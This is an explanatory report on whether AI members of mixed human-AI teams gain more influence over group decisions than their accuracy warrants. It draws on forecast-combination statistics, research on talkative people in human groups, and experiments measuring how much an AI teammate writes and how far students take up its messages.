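# AI participants dominating the reasoning of mixed human and AI teams

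## What would it mean for an AI to have too much influence in a group?

In a mixed human and AI team, people and at least one AI system discuss a problem and reach a decision together. The AI systems run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies then train these models further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A language model can read a long thread in moments and reply to every point in it. Researchers who study these teams want to know how much the AI sways the people, and whether it sways them more than its accuracy justifies.

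Suppose three colleagues and an AI have to estimate how many weeks it will take to move their company's records to a new system. Before they talk, the colleagues write down 8, 9 and 10 weeks, and the AI estimates 13. In the chat that follows, the AI writes more than half the words, gives six reasons for 13 and answers each objection within seconds. The group settles on 12. The job takes ten and a half weeks, so the group's answer is off by a week and a half, while the average of the four first estimates, 10 weeks, is off by only half a week.

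The AI seems to have had too much influence, but one meeting is not enough to tell. "Too much" only has meaning relative to how much influence would have been right. Over a year of such meetings, the AI might turn out to be the best estimator of the four, and then its colleagues would be right to lean towards its estimates, even though doing so hurt their result this time.

### Roles and tasks

The AI in this meeting is an AI member, so it participates in the discussion and argues about the substance. Companies already sell something close to this. Anthropic released Claude Tag to business customers in June 2026. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* describes an AI that reads the threads in a team's shared channel and responds there. Cat Wu, who heads product for two of its sister tools, told Fortune (2026) that when it works in a channel "everyone can see it, and everyone can jump in". OpenAI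 piloted a similar idea in ChatGPT group chats, where it taught the model to decide from the flow of the conversation when to respond and when to stay quiet. That pilot has ended, and users could no longer start or join a group chat from July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

An AI facilitator, by contrast, manages the discussion by summing up, keeping to the agenda and prompting quiet members. Its designers do not intend it to argue for an answer. Microsoft offers a Facilitator for Teams meetings that takes notes, lists decisions and open questions, and answers open-ended questions in the meeting chat. From February 2027, Microsoft (2026) plans to have it detect gaps in what the participants know and post answers from a web search without being asked. A factual answer at the right moment can decide a meeting, so an AI facilitator may sometimes influence the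 outcome as a member would.

In its third role, the AI advises one person and the others never see the exchange. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared facilitator with a private one for each member, because people increasingly bring their own assistants into meetings. Private advice makes the AI's influence harder to trace. If three colleagues repeat what the same model told them before the meeting, the group hears one opinion as the views of three people.

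To test whether a group decided well, experimenters need problems with a correct answer, and two such tasks recur in this research. One is the hidden profile task, in which each member holds different facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Córdova and colleagues had groups of three choose among three candidates for a faculty post. Each participant saw six attributes of every candidate, four that everyone saw and two that only they saw, so the group as a whole held ten. The correct candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional", but each participant's own information pointed to a different candidate. Of 46 groups that worked without any AI, only 15 agreed on the correct one. Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Córdova and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of facts, partly to quiet members who never share what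 they know, and partly to groups adopting a favourite before they have looked at the alternatives.

In a survival ranking task, by contrast, everyone has the same information, and the group ranks salvaged items by their use for staying alive. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a winter version, set after a crash landing in a remote, freezing place. People ranked the items alone, discussed them for ten minutes in a three-member chat that could include one or two AIs, and then ranked them alone again. The score depends on how close a ranking is to one made by experts. *tAIfa* (2025), an experiment with AI feedback to teams, also scored teams higher when their list was closer to the experts' list. A simple way to compute such a score is to add up how many places apart each item is in the two lists.

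Both tasks have weaknesses as tests of an AI member. Survival exercises have been in print for decades (Yan and colleagues adapted theirs from a 1987 version), so a language model's training text may include the expert ranking, and its accurate answers may come from recall rather than reasoning. In a hidden profile, by contrast, an AI that has only the shared facts can reason soundly from them and still argue for the wrong candidate.

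### Airtime, influence and accuracy

Everyday talk about dominant people mixes up three quantities. Airtime is a participant's share of the group's speaking time, words or messages. Influence weight is how much the group's final decision shifts when that participant's view changes, as a share of the total influence of all participants. Accuracy is how close the participant's own answer is to the truth.

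Talking the most and having the most influence need not go together. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) recounts an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, in which teams of two students and an AI discussed whether to send a rescue team after a climber in a storm. The AI talked the most in all 16 teams but added the least new information, and others took up its contributions at a rate that did not differ significantly from the rate for the students' contributions. With only 16 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and uptake in a chat is not the same as influence on the final decision. Still, if talking more were the same as having more influence, others should have taken up the AI's contributions noticeably more often than the students'.

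Some designers directly limit the AI's share of the conversation. In a five-week classroom study, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (*Out of sync*, 2026) held their AI teammate to roughly 30 percent of the turns so that it would not crowd out the students. Each of the 17 teams had about three students plus the AI, so an equal share would have been about a quarter, slightly less than the AI had.

Influence weight is harder to observe than airtime. An experimenter has to know what each participant thought before the discussion and what the group decided after it, across many groups. The cleanest method is to vary the AI's opening answer at random and measure how much the final decisions change with it. In the records meeting, the group's answer of 12 was three quarters of the way from the colleagues' average of 9 to the AI's 13, which implies an influence weight of 0.75 for the AI if the three colleagues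 counted equally. That figure comes from a single meeting and may partly reflect chance.

An AI can gain a large influence over a group in several ways. It may talk a great deal, raising most of the considerations itself and leaving little room for others. It may also benefit from what people believe about the source. Nixon and colleagues point to research in both directions: people discount an algorithm's judgment after they have seen it err (algorithm aversion), yet under other conditions they prefer it to a human's (algorithm appreciation). Among people, too, expectations about status govern who speaks and whose contributions the group values, and the resulting hierarchies form quickly. The AI's arguments may also persuade through their content. It may know a fact that nobody else in the group knows, and discussion is meant to let such facts change the group's view. An AI that replies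 within seconds will also often speak early, and the group can come to favour an early answer and judge all others against it.

Of these four routes to influence, only the content of the arguments is inherently connected to being right, and only loosely, since a wrong answer can come with good-sounding reasons. An AI that gains influence through volume, reputation or speed may or may not deserve it, and we can't tell which without knowing how much influence it should have.

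### The warranted weight

For numerical estimates there is a precise answer. Suppose that each participant misses the truth by a random amount, that the misses average out to zero over many questions, and that one participant's miss carries no information about another's. In statistical terms, the errors are unbiased and independent. Let sᵢ² stand for the error variance of participant i, which is the average of the squared misses. The group's answer is a weighted average of the individual estimates, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Its expected squared error is the sum of all wᵢ²sᵢ², and the weights that make this sum smallest are

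wᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/sⱼ²)

where the sum below the line runs over all participants. This is the warranted weight. The formula follows from a balance. A little extra weight on participant i raises the group's expected error in proportion to wᵢsᵢ². If that product were larger for one participant than for another, the group could gain by shifting some weight between them. At the best weights all the products are equal, so each weight is inversely proportional to its participant's error variance.

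If each of the three colleagues has an error variance of 4 (a typical miss of two weeks) and the AI has a variance of 2 (about 1.4 weeks), the inverse variances are 0.25 for each colleague and 0.5 for the AI, which add up to 1.25. The AI's warranted weight is therefore 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and each colleague's is 0.2. The expected squared error under these and other weights is as follows.

| How the group forms its answer | AI's weight | Each colleague's weight | Expected squared error |
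|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues without the AI | 0 | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Warranted weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Each colleague moves halfway to the AI, then equal weights | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| AI dominates | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| AI alone | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Although the AI is clearly the most accurate participant, it has too much influence at a weight of 0.7. Its colleagues are individually less accurate, but their errors are independent and partly cancel out, and a group that hardly listens to them loses this benefit. Influence is disproportionate in this sense when a participant's influence weight is higher than the warranted weight, which can happen even if the participant is a good adviser.

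An AI can have too much influence and still help the group on balance. With the AI's weight at 0.7, the four still do better than the three colleagues would alone (a squared error of 1.10 against 1.33), and they do worse only once the weight passes 0.8. An experiment that only compares groups with and without an AI would therefore show a benefit at 0.7 and miss the excess influence. The effect in this example is moderate. A squared error of 0.80 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.89 weeks and one of 1.10 to 1.05 weeks, so dominance adds about a day to this group's typical miss.

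The row in which the colleagues move halfway is the closest to how meetings go. Each colleague hears the AI out and moves halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, and then all four estimates count equally in the final average. The AI nominally has a quarter of the weight, but half of each colleague's estimate now comes from the AI, so its real weight is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The expected squared error rises to about 0.97, which is worse than if nobody had moved and the group had averaged the first estimates. Some movement would have helped. If each colleague had moved a fifth of the way, the AI's weight would have been exactly 0.4. The group does at least as well as with no movement until colleagues move more than two fifths of the way. Beyond that, the discussion makes the group less accurate, even though the final average still counts everyone's estimate equally.

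Repeated rounds make this worse, because participants who keep their estimates gain influence as others move toward them. If the colleagues move halfway toward the AI's estimate again in a second round while the AI keeps its original figure, the AI's weight rises to about 0.81 and the expected squared error to 1.37, slightly more than the colleagues would have had without any AI.

The warranted weights depend on the formula's assumptions as well as the numbers put into it. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of work on averaging forecasts, much of it building on a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Its general formula for the best weights uses each forecaster's variance and the covariances between forecasters' errors. The version above is the special case in which the covariances are zero. Colleagues in one company read the same reports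 and share the same blind spots, so their errors tend to be correlated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25 with one another and none with the AI's, the AI's warranted weight in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.5, because three overlapping opinions hold less information than three separate ones. Similarly, two AI members with identical errors warrant a combined weight of 0.4, while the formula for independent errors would give them 0.57. If the AI's estimates also run two weeks too high on average, on top of the random errors, the warranted weight for a single AI falls from 0.4 to about 0.18.

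In practice, a group has to estimate the error variances from its members' track records, and estimates from short track records are poor. Forecasters run into this so often that they speak of a "forecast combination puzzle", in which plain averages that ignore past accuracy often beat elaborate weights that should in theory be better. Wang and colleagues mention that in M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. In the example, equal weights give the AI too little influence, but they add only 0.075 to the squared error. A group that knows little about its members' accuracy can therefore reasonably use equal weights. If the AI's estimated warranted weight is 0.4, a study that finds an actual weight of 0.45 has found nothing notable, whereas a weight of 0.7 or 0.8 would be notable.

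### When discussion improves an estimate

The halfway example is one step of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In the model, each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Under broad conditions, everyone converges on one number, which is a weighted average of the first estimates. The weights in that final average show how much influence each person had. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) used this model to explain why some experiments found that discussion improves group estimates and others found that it makes them worse.

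They observe that free discussion lets a few people gain far more influence than the rest, which moves the group's average estimate towards theirs. The move tends to help if the most influential person's first estimate is on the same side of the average as the truth, and hurts if it is on the other side. If influence is unrelated to where a person's estimate lies, the chance that discussion helps is roughly the share of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth, which the paper calls φ. Discussion should therefore improve the average more often than not when φ is above one half, and worsen it more often than not when φ is below one half.

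Becker and colleagues reanalysed data from four earlier studies and then ran a new experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20. The ten questions had known numerical answers, such as the price of a Picasso at auction or the number of gun violence incidents in Chicago in a year. In 100 groups, members gave an estimate, chatted freely for three minutes and gave another. In the other 100, members saw only each other's numbers and revised their own over several rounds. The researchers used a pre-test to choose questions on which the majority would be on the side of the truth about as often as on the wrong side.

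Across all questions, discussion improved the group's mean in 54 percent of the trials, which could easily be due to chance. When most members were on the truth side of the average, discussion brought the mean closer to the truth in 69 percent of the new trials and 66 percent of the old ones. When most were on the wrong side, it did so in only 40 percent and 36 percent. The 40 percent alone is not clearly different from chance, but the gap between the two kinds of question is statistically significant in both sets of data. When people exchanged only numbers, it made little difference which side the majority was on.

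Groups were significantly more likely to improve when the person who wrote the most messages had a first estimate that pointed in the right direction. Talkativeness had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.01 in the old data, 0.05 in the new). The paper's evidence for the mechanism as a whole is weaker. A direct test of whether φ matters more in groups with more unequal talk gave results in the expected direction, but they could well be noise. Becker and colleagues also concede that message count is a crude measure of influence, and that anonymous strangers in a three-minute chat differ from coworkers who know each other.

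All of these participants were human, so anything about AI members is an inference from the theory. The theory fits AI members less neatly in one respect, because the dominant person in a human group varies from group to group, much like a random draw, whereas an AI member may be the same model in every meeting. The effect of its dominance then depends on how often that model's estimate lies on the truth side of the group's average. In the example with variances of 4 and 2, if errors are normally distributed, the AI's estimate falls on the truth side of the four-way average about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for any one colleague. A gentle pull towards the AI is therefore more likely to bring the group closer to the truth than a gentle pull towards a colleague, but it still moves the group further away on about two questions in five.

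A group can also overshoot, moving so far towards an influential member that its answer passes the truth and ends up worse on the other side. Becker and colleagues assume this seldom happens, and people in their data did make fairly small revisions. That assumption fails in the records meeting. The AI's answer of 13 was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, so as the AI's weight rose from 0.25, the group's answer would have improved until it reached the true value of 10.5 at a weight of 0.375. Any weight above 0.5 made the group's answer worse than a plain average, and the AI's weight reached 0.75. People who adopt an AI's answer outright, when they would have moved only slightly towards a colleague's, will overshoot more often than the human data suggest.

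### Yes-or-no choices

Many decisions, such as whether to hire a candidate, have no midpoint. In these cases, the AI's influence shows in how often the group ends up with the AI's answer. Judging that influence requires knowing how often the group adopts the answer when it is right and how often when it is wrong. The overall rate of agreement is of little use, because a group with good judgment of its own would agree with a good AI most of the time anyway.

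A group that gives an AI its proper weight can still adopt most of the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right on 80 percent of questions and each of its three colleagues is right on 70 percent, all independently. A majority vote of the colleagues alone is right 78.4 percent of the time. The best rule for combining all four answers is to adopt the AI's answer unless all three colleagues disagree with it, which gives the right answer 84.7 percent of the time. Under this rule, the group adopts 97 percent of the AI's right answers and 66 percent of its wrong ones.

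Adopting an AI's wrong answer is over-reliance in the usual sense of the word, and a researcher who counts such cases learns something about the harm done. The count does not show by itself that the AI's influence exceeds what it warrants. For that, the researcher has to compare the two rates with what a well-weighted group would have done. A group that always follows the AI in this example is right 80 percent of the time, and its whole loss against the best rule comes from the occasions on which three people agreed with each other and gave way. On those occasions the people are right about three times in four. This is why experiments that record each person's answer before the AI speaks are so much more informative than those that record only the outcome. (If the colleagues tend to fall for the same trick questions, their agreement is weaker evidence and the AI warrants more.)

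### Questions of value

Each of these standards measures error against a true answer. Yan and colleagues gave some of their groups an ethical dilemma about an autonomous vehicle instead of the survival ranking, and it has no expert solution. The Irvine rescue problem mixes factual and moral questions. How fast the storm will arrive and how likely the rescuers are to die are matters of fact, on which an AI may have a better or worse record than the students. Midway through the discussion, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route, which raised the moral question of what rescuers owe to someone that reckless. Answers to that question have no error variance, so the formula can't be applied and there is no warranted weight in this sense. Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers can say what an error would be,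 but still has no answer key from which to compute anybody's record.

The AI's influence weight is still well defined in such cases, because one can still change the AI's position and measure how far the group's choice moves. Whether that movement is too large has to depend on something other than accuracy, such as whether the people who must live with the decision had a say in it. Ordinary decisions often include a question of this kind without anyone pointing it out. The faculty-hiring task has a correct candidate only because the experimenters told everyone to count the exceptional attributes. A real committee has to decide how much good teaching should count against good research, and any scoring scheme an AI member proposes includes a judgment about that.

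## Do the people who talk most sway human groups, and are they right more often?

Most psychologists who studied talkative members of human groups measured leadership. They had a group without an appointed leader work together, then asked the members who had led it. The people who had spoken most tended to get the most nominations. Some researchers went further and proposed the babble hypothesis, which holds that only the quantity of talk decides who emerges as leader, whatever its quality.

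### Talk and leadership

Researchers agree that speaking time and leadership are correlated, but for a long time they could not explain why. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing the babble hypothesis* that the older experiments offered as evidence of a causal effect restricted what participants could say to each other or how much reliable information they had. Studies with freer conversation often did not account for traits, such as intelligence, that might make a person both talk more and lead better.

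MacLaren and colleagues put 256 students into 33 groups of four to ten people. Each group had ten minutes to plan and an hour to play a military or business simulation on a computer. The members also nominated leaders. Speaking time still had a direct effect on nominations after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. The effect also remained after they corrected for the possibility that speaking time itself results from whatever makes people leaders (endogeneity). Being male in itself brought about one extra nomination on average.

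Testing whether only the quantity of speech matters, rather than whether it matters at all, would require scoring the content of what people said. In *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders*, MacLaren told PsyPost that the team may not yet have found a way to do this that keeps out the observer's own bias. MacLaren also cautioned that the findings are less consistent where formal positions already determine who has status.

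A second team got a similar result with a different task. The study is described in *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an account from Louisiana State University, where one of the researchers works. In it, 198 students in 38 teams met over Zoom to play a simulated ascent of Mount Everest. Each member had unique information, such as a weather forecast or details of a climber's health, so everyone had about the same reason to speak. The researchers assigned the roles at random, measured each person's share of the speaking time from the recordings, and asked the members afterwards who had led and who had talked most. More talk led to higher leadership ratings. Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues add in *Signaling with babble?* that members could easily tell how much the others had spoken, and that gender made little difference once speaking time was taken into account.

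Assigning roles at random helps to establish the direction of cause, because a role with more to report makes its holder talk more, whatever their personality. It doesn't settle the question completely, because such a role may also look more important, and its holder might get credit for the role rather than for talking.

### From leadership to decisions

A group can call someone its leader and still decide against them. In 1958 the psychologist Henry Riecken published an experiment that came closer to measuring influence over decisions. He had groups of four discuss several problems and noted who talked most and least. For a later problem, he gave either the most or the least talkative member of each group a hint that pointed to an unusually good solution. The groups adopted that solution more often when the talkative member had the hint. Since the hint was the same, the difference must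 have come from the person who had it. Perhaps nobody believed the quiet members, or perhaps they mentioned the idea once and let it drop.

Henningsen and Henningsen gave 255 participants in 57 groups a desert survival ranking task and had them communicate by passing notes. The most communicative member's contributions significantly influenced the group's score, while the most expert member's did not. Nobody spoke, so a loud voice or a habit of interrupting can't explain this result. Of these experiments, this one is the most like a group chat. The difference in influence between the two kinds of member may still be small, because one effect can reach statistical significance and another miss it even when they are close in size.

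Preston Bottger came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar task, the NASA moon exercise, in which a crew stranded on the moon ranks its equipment. Bottger's doctoral thesis, *Group composition and performance*, which had 400 participants and 70 groups, compared members' perceived influence with their actual influence. Perceived influence depended mainly on how much a person participated, while actual influence depended mainly on expertise. This contrast, which Bottger published in 1984, is a serious problem for using leadership ratings to measure influence. On this evidence, people may remember a talkative colleague as decisive when the group went with someone who knew more.

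Bottger's result also needs some care, because influence is hard to separate from accuracy. Measuring influence by how close the group's answer lies to each member's own tends to favour accurate members. Individual errors partly cancel in the group's answer, so it tends to lie closer to the truth than most members' answers do, and therefore closer to the accurate members' answers, even if nobody gave them extra weight. In the earlier example, the three colleagues each have an error variance of 4 and the AI has one of 2. If all four estimates count equally, the AI's will typically lie 1.4 weeks from the group's answer and a colleague's 1.7 weeks. Judging by closeness would credit the AI with more influence than its colleagues, although all four had the same, so a fair test has to allow for differences in accuracy.

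### Whether groups can tell who knows most

In what psychologists call eureka problems, everyone recognizes the correct answer as soon as somebody says it, so it hardly matters who speaks most, provided that the person with the answer speaks. Littlepage and colleagues (1995), in *An Input-Process-Output Analysis of Influence and Performance in Problem-Solving Groups*, chose a desert survival ranking task because it has a correct answer that is not self-evident, and had students complete it both alone and in small groups. Members of such a group can't check a proposed ranking directly, so they have to judge the person who proposes it. They are then influenced by those they perceive as expert, but their perceptions only partly match real expertise.

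Bonner, Soderberg and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence on perception with 360 people who made estimates alone and then in face-to-face groups. The group's decision moved towards a member's preference when the others thought that member had relevant experience. Coll, Bain and colleagues, in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, confirmed that accurate feedback on performance made people better at identifying experts. People in most meetings get no such feedback, because they learn the outcome of a decision months later or never.

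Talk and knowledge can also both bring influence within the same group. Cheng and colleagues (2013) distinguished dominance, which rests on assertiveness and intimidation, from prestige, which rests on skills that others respect. Members' ratings of one another on each predicted who influenced the group's decisions. According to the review *Dominance and Prestige*, prestigious people gained influence through the substance of what they contributed, while dominant people seem to have gained it by talking more and being more assertive. This may partly explain why Bottger's experts and the Henningsens' heavy note-writers could each come out ahead, since a different kind of influence may have been stronger in each experiment.

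### Are talkative people more accurate?

The evidence suggests that talkative people are at most slightly better informed than others, so their influence could do harm. The larger of Becker and colleagues' two correlations between talkativeness and accuracy was 0.05, which means that talkativeness accounts for only a quarter of one percent of the variation in accuracy. They had reason to expect a link, because earlier research had linked accuracy to confidence. *Talkativeness and verbal aptitude* found no relationship between students' scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and how much they talked while getting acquainted or solving a problem in a group.

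But according to LSU's account, other research has found that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence. Speaking time might also reflect expertise more clearly among people who know their own strengths. In a team with a lawyer and an engineer, for example, the lawyer might talk more about contracts. Few of Becker's participants, by contrast, can have known much about the subjects of their questions. Bottger found that groups used their members' abilities best when people participated in proportion to their expertise, which suggests that participation doesn't always match expertise.

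Giving a talkative person extra influence makes a group less accurate even if that person is as accurate as everyone else. If five people make independent estimates, each with an error variance of 4, and the group weights them equally, its expected squared error is 0.8. If one person's estimate gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the error rises to 1.25.

More accurate people do sometimes gain more influence in other ways. In an earlier experiment by Becker, people who saw only each other's numerical estimates shifted their own towards those of the more accurate members, because those members revised less. Groups in the newer experiment likewise improved when the stubborn members were accurate and got worse when they were not, but there was no reliable improvement overall.

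### How talk turns into influence

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that dominant people gain influence because they seem competent. In one of their two 2009 studies, they filmed groups working on maths problems. People in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people in the bottom quarter, according to an interview with Anderson quoted in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*. The two sets of people were equally competent, but their groups judged the dominant members more able. Someone who keeps offering answers behaves as a capable person would, and the rest of the group has little other evidence of ability.

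In the same study, 94 percent of the groups' final answers were the first answer that anyone had suggested. This is weaker evidence that early proposals stick than it looks, because the first answer to a maths problem is often right, and a group that has the right answer has no reason to look for another. The figure is more worrying in combination with the other one, because if groups rarely look past the first proposal, whoever proposes most readily also decides the answer most often.

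Repetition offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't require listeners to judge the speaker's ability. Henningsen and Henningsen discuss their results in terms of the linear discrepancy model, in which each message moves a listener a fixed fraction of the way towards the speaker's position. If the fraction is 5 percent, ten messages close 40 percent of the gap and forty messages close 87 percent. When other people argue back, the listener ends up near an average of all the positions, weighted by the number of messages supporting each one. In this model, a speaker who writes half of the messages gets about half of the influence, as long as everybody keeps arguing for their original view and all messages are equally persuasive. Real listeners get bored, so the model probably exaggerates the effect of later messages.

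### Group size

The most talkative member has more of an advantage in some groups than in others. In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta asked 150 undergraduates, in ten groups of five and ten groups of ten, to act as a university committee on plagiarism. Each participant ranked 13 issues, such as the extent of the copying and the student's earlier work, by their importance to the case. After the groups had talked for about twenty minutes, everyone ranked the issues again, this time according to what the group had said and agreed.

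In groups of ten, members' second rankings agreed more with those of the most talkative person than with those of the fifth most talkative. Groups of five showed no such difference, even though the fifth most talkative person in a group of five is the quietest. Members of the small groups agreed most with the people they had exchanged the most turns with.

Fay and colleagues attribute the difference to how people talk in each setting. In a small group, much of the discussion consists of two people answering each other. After one person and then another had spoken, the first spoke next 42 percent of the time in the small groups and 29 percent in the large ones. Speakers in the small groups also took shorter turns and interrupted each other more. In a large group, speakers address the whole room, and the few who speak most reach everybody.

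A second experiment supported this explanation. Fay and colleagues played the recordings to 100 people who had not taken part. These listeners agreed more with the dominant speaker after hearing a large group, but not after hearing a small one. They could not exchange turns with anyone, so the difference must have come from how the original speakers talked.

The participants' second rankings recorded what they thought the group had concluded about a case with no correct answer, which is quite different from making a decision. The result also fits poorly with the note-passing experiment, where groups had four or five members on average and the most communicative member still had influence. The Henningsens measured a joint ranking, while Fay and colleagues measured each person's own impression afterwards, and a talkative member may sway a joint ranking more easily than individual impressions.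 Passing notes may also change who addresses whom. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

### Which comes first, respect or talk?

Groups give more speaking time to people they already respect, so respect could lead to talk as well as result from it. Agreement can also lead people to talk more. Before discussion began in the plagiarism experiment, the people who would go on to talk most already agreed more with the rest of their group than the comparison speakers did (0.49 against 0.40 on a transformed correlation scale). Fay and colleagues corrected for this before estimating anyone's influence, because otherwise a person who started out near everyone else would have seemed to pull the group towards a position it already held. Henningsen and Henningsen likewise found that how much the most communicative member contributed depended on how close that member had started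 to the group's average.

In a 1965 experiment, Alex Bavelas and colleagues tested whether getting a person to talk more would make the group see them as more of a leader. Each person in a discussion had a small panel of lights that only they could see. They were told that a green light meant they were helping the discussion and a red light meant they were hindering it. The researchers then gave a quiet member green lights for speaking and gave the others red lights. The quiet member talked more, and the group afterwards ranked that person higher as a leader. The increase in talking came before the higher ranking, but the praise may also have made the person more confident, and the red lights held the others back.

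Riecken's experiment leaves this question open, because he gave the hint to people who were already talkative or quiet and did not change how much they talked. Their groups may have responded to the talk itself or to a reputation from the earlier discussions. In most groups, talking and respect probably reinforce each other, because a member who earns some respect gets to speak more often and then has more chances to earn respect.

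### A participant that never tires

A person who wants to dominate a meeting has to find something to say, hold the floor, and put up with colleagues' irritation. LSU's account suggests that colleagues of a "Chatty Charlie" should speak up more to dilute the effect. This advice fails against an AI member that replies once to every message a person writes, because it always writes half of the messages, no matter how many people join in or how much they write.

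The effect of this on accuracy would depend heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that an AI sending half of the messages has half of the influence, consistent with the linear discrepancy model, and that the error variances are still 4 for each person and 2 for the AI. With three people, the AI's warranted weight is 0.4. A weight of 0.5 would still let the AI help the team, with an expected squared error of 0.83 against a best possible 0.80. With ten people, the warranted weight is only 0.17, and a weight of 0.5 would give an expected squared error of 0.60, which is worse than the 0.40 the people would have had without the AI.

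Small teams are also open to influence through direct exchanges. In groups of five, people agreed most with those who had exchanged turns with them. A human member can keep up only a few exchanges at once, but an AI that replies to everyone becomes a frequent partner for the whole group. It may also make the first proposal, before anyone else has finished reading the question.

An AI may also lack a limit that seems to reduce the harm talkative people do. The talkative members of the plagiarism groups already tended to agree with the others, so they couldn't pull them as far. If three people in a planning meeting estimate 9 weeks on average and the most talkative of them estimates 9.5, the average moves by only half a week even if the others defer completely. An AI that answers every message will do so just as readily when its own estimate is 13, and deferring completely to it would move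 the average by 4 weeks.

These predictions assume that people treat a message from an AI as they would treat one from a colleague, and there are reasons to doubt that. Loignon and colleagues describe speaking time as a visible signal from which people infer a quality they can't see. The inference has some basis among humans, since most people hesitate to talk at length about things they know nothing about. A language model can write at length on any subject with almost no effort, so the amount it writes is no evidence of what it knows. The teams on Everest noticed quite accurately who was talking most, and people who notice the same about an AI could decide to discount it. An AI that everyone regards as an assistant also starts with a fairly fixed position in the group, and the link between talk and leadership is less consistent where positions are fixed. However, a group can adopt the first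 number an AI proposes even if it doesn't see the AI as its leader.

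## Do AI members talk more than the humans, and do the humans follow them?

Two experiments at the University of California, Irvine, recorded how much an AI member wrote and what its teammates did with its messages. Nia Nixon's group released the mountain-rescue experiment in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. The older experiment, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), compared 37 teams of two students and an AI with 37 teams of three students. Each team had 20 minutes to agree by text chat on a ranking of 15 items in either the moon or the winter version of a survival task. The AI ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its instructions were to work towards a solution with its teammates, be friendly, and keep its replies short and natural.

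### Messages and words

The AI wrote 23 messages on average, compared with 17 for each student in its teams and 22 for each student in all-human teams. These differences were not statistically significant. Message length differed far more, with the AI averaging about 31 words per message, almost four times the average of 8 for the students working with it. (The published table swaps these two figures, but the text and the significance tests make clear that the AI wrote the longer messages.) Choi and colleagues describe the AI's word count as "nearly three times higher", which fits the figures if it means that the difference of about 23 words is nearly three times the students' 8.

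The AI wrote about 40 percent of its team's messages, not far above an equal third, but around 70 percent of the words. Multiplying the average number of messages by their average length gives roughly 700 words for the AI and 275 for the two students together. Each student wrote about 140 words, compared with 200 in the all-human teams. These estimates are rough, but the gap is large. Reading the AI's 700 words would take about three minutes of a 20-minute session.

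In the rescue experiment, the AI talked the most in every team, even though the researchers limited the length of its messages. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google. The consultant Scott Graffius notes in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026) that the limit was 50 tokens, which are the pieces of words that a language model processes. Fifty tokens make roughly 35 to 40 English words, and an average message from Choi's AI would have fitted within that limit.

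### Group Communication Analysis

Both experiments used Group Communication Analysis, a method that Nia Dowell and colleagues published in 2019. Software represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers, calculates how similar the message is to the ones before and after it, and gives every participant six scores. The table shows the averages from the survival teams.

| Measure | What a high score means | AI | Students with an AI | Students without an AI |
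|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Contributes more than an equal share | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | Stays close to their own earlier messages | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Overall responsivity | Picks up what teammates have said | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | Teammates pick up what they have said | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Newness | Adds information instead of repeating it | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
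| Communication density | Conveys much in few words | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The participation measure seems to count messages regardless of length. A third plus 0.07 is about 40 percent, which matches the AI's share of the messages, not of the words. The AI in the rescue experiment therefore led its teams in participation by taking more turns, which the cap on message length could not have prevented.

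The AI's scores for cohesion and newness show that it repeated itself and its teammates more than the students did. The students asked for some of this repetition. Once they recognized the AI, often by its flat tone and long messages, many began to use it as a secretary, asking it to "go over the list one more time" or to put the items in order. A summary of a 15-item list is long and contains nothing new, even when the team needs it. The AI's low density score also partly reflects the length of its messages, since the measure relates content to the number of words.

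Choi and colleagues conclude that the AI was poor at picking up social cues. In one team, a student praised the group's work with the slang word "fire", and the AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon. Yet the AI's responsivity in the table is about the same as the students', because it kept to the subject of the conversation even where it misjudged the tone.

### Did the students follow the AI?

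As in the rescue experiment, the AI's social impact in the survival teams did not differ significantly from the students'. This also counts against the idea that an AI member takes over a group just by talking a lot. The result is fairly informative because there were more survival teams than rescue teams. Based on the averages and their spread, the AI's true social impact score could be about a third higher than its teammates', but is very unlikely to be twice as high.

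However, social impact measures average uptake per message, so an AI with the same score as its teammates still gets more total uptake if it writes more messages. If the AI wrote 40 percent of the messages and the two students wrote 30 percent each, its total uptake would be a third higher than either student's. In the linear discrepancy model, where each message moves listeners a fixed fraction of the way toward the speaker's position, the AI would have an influence weight of about 0.4.

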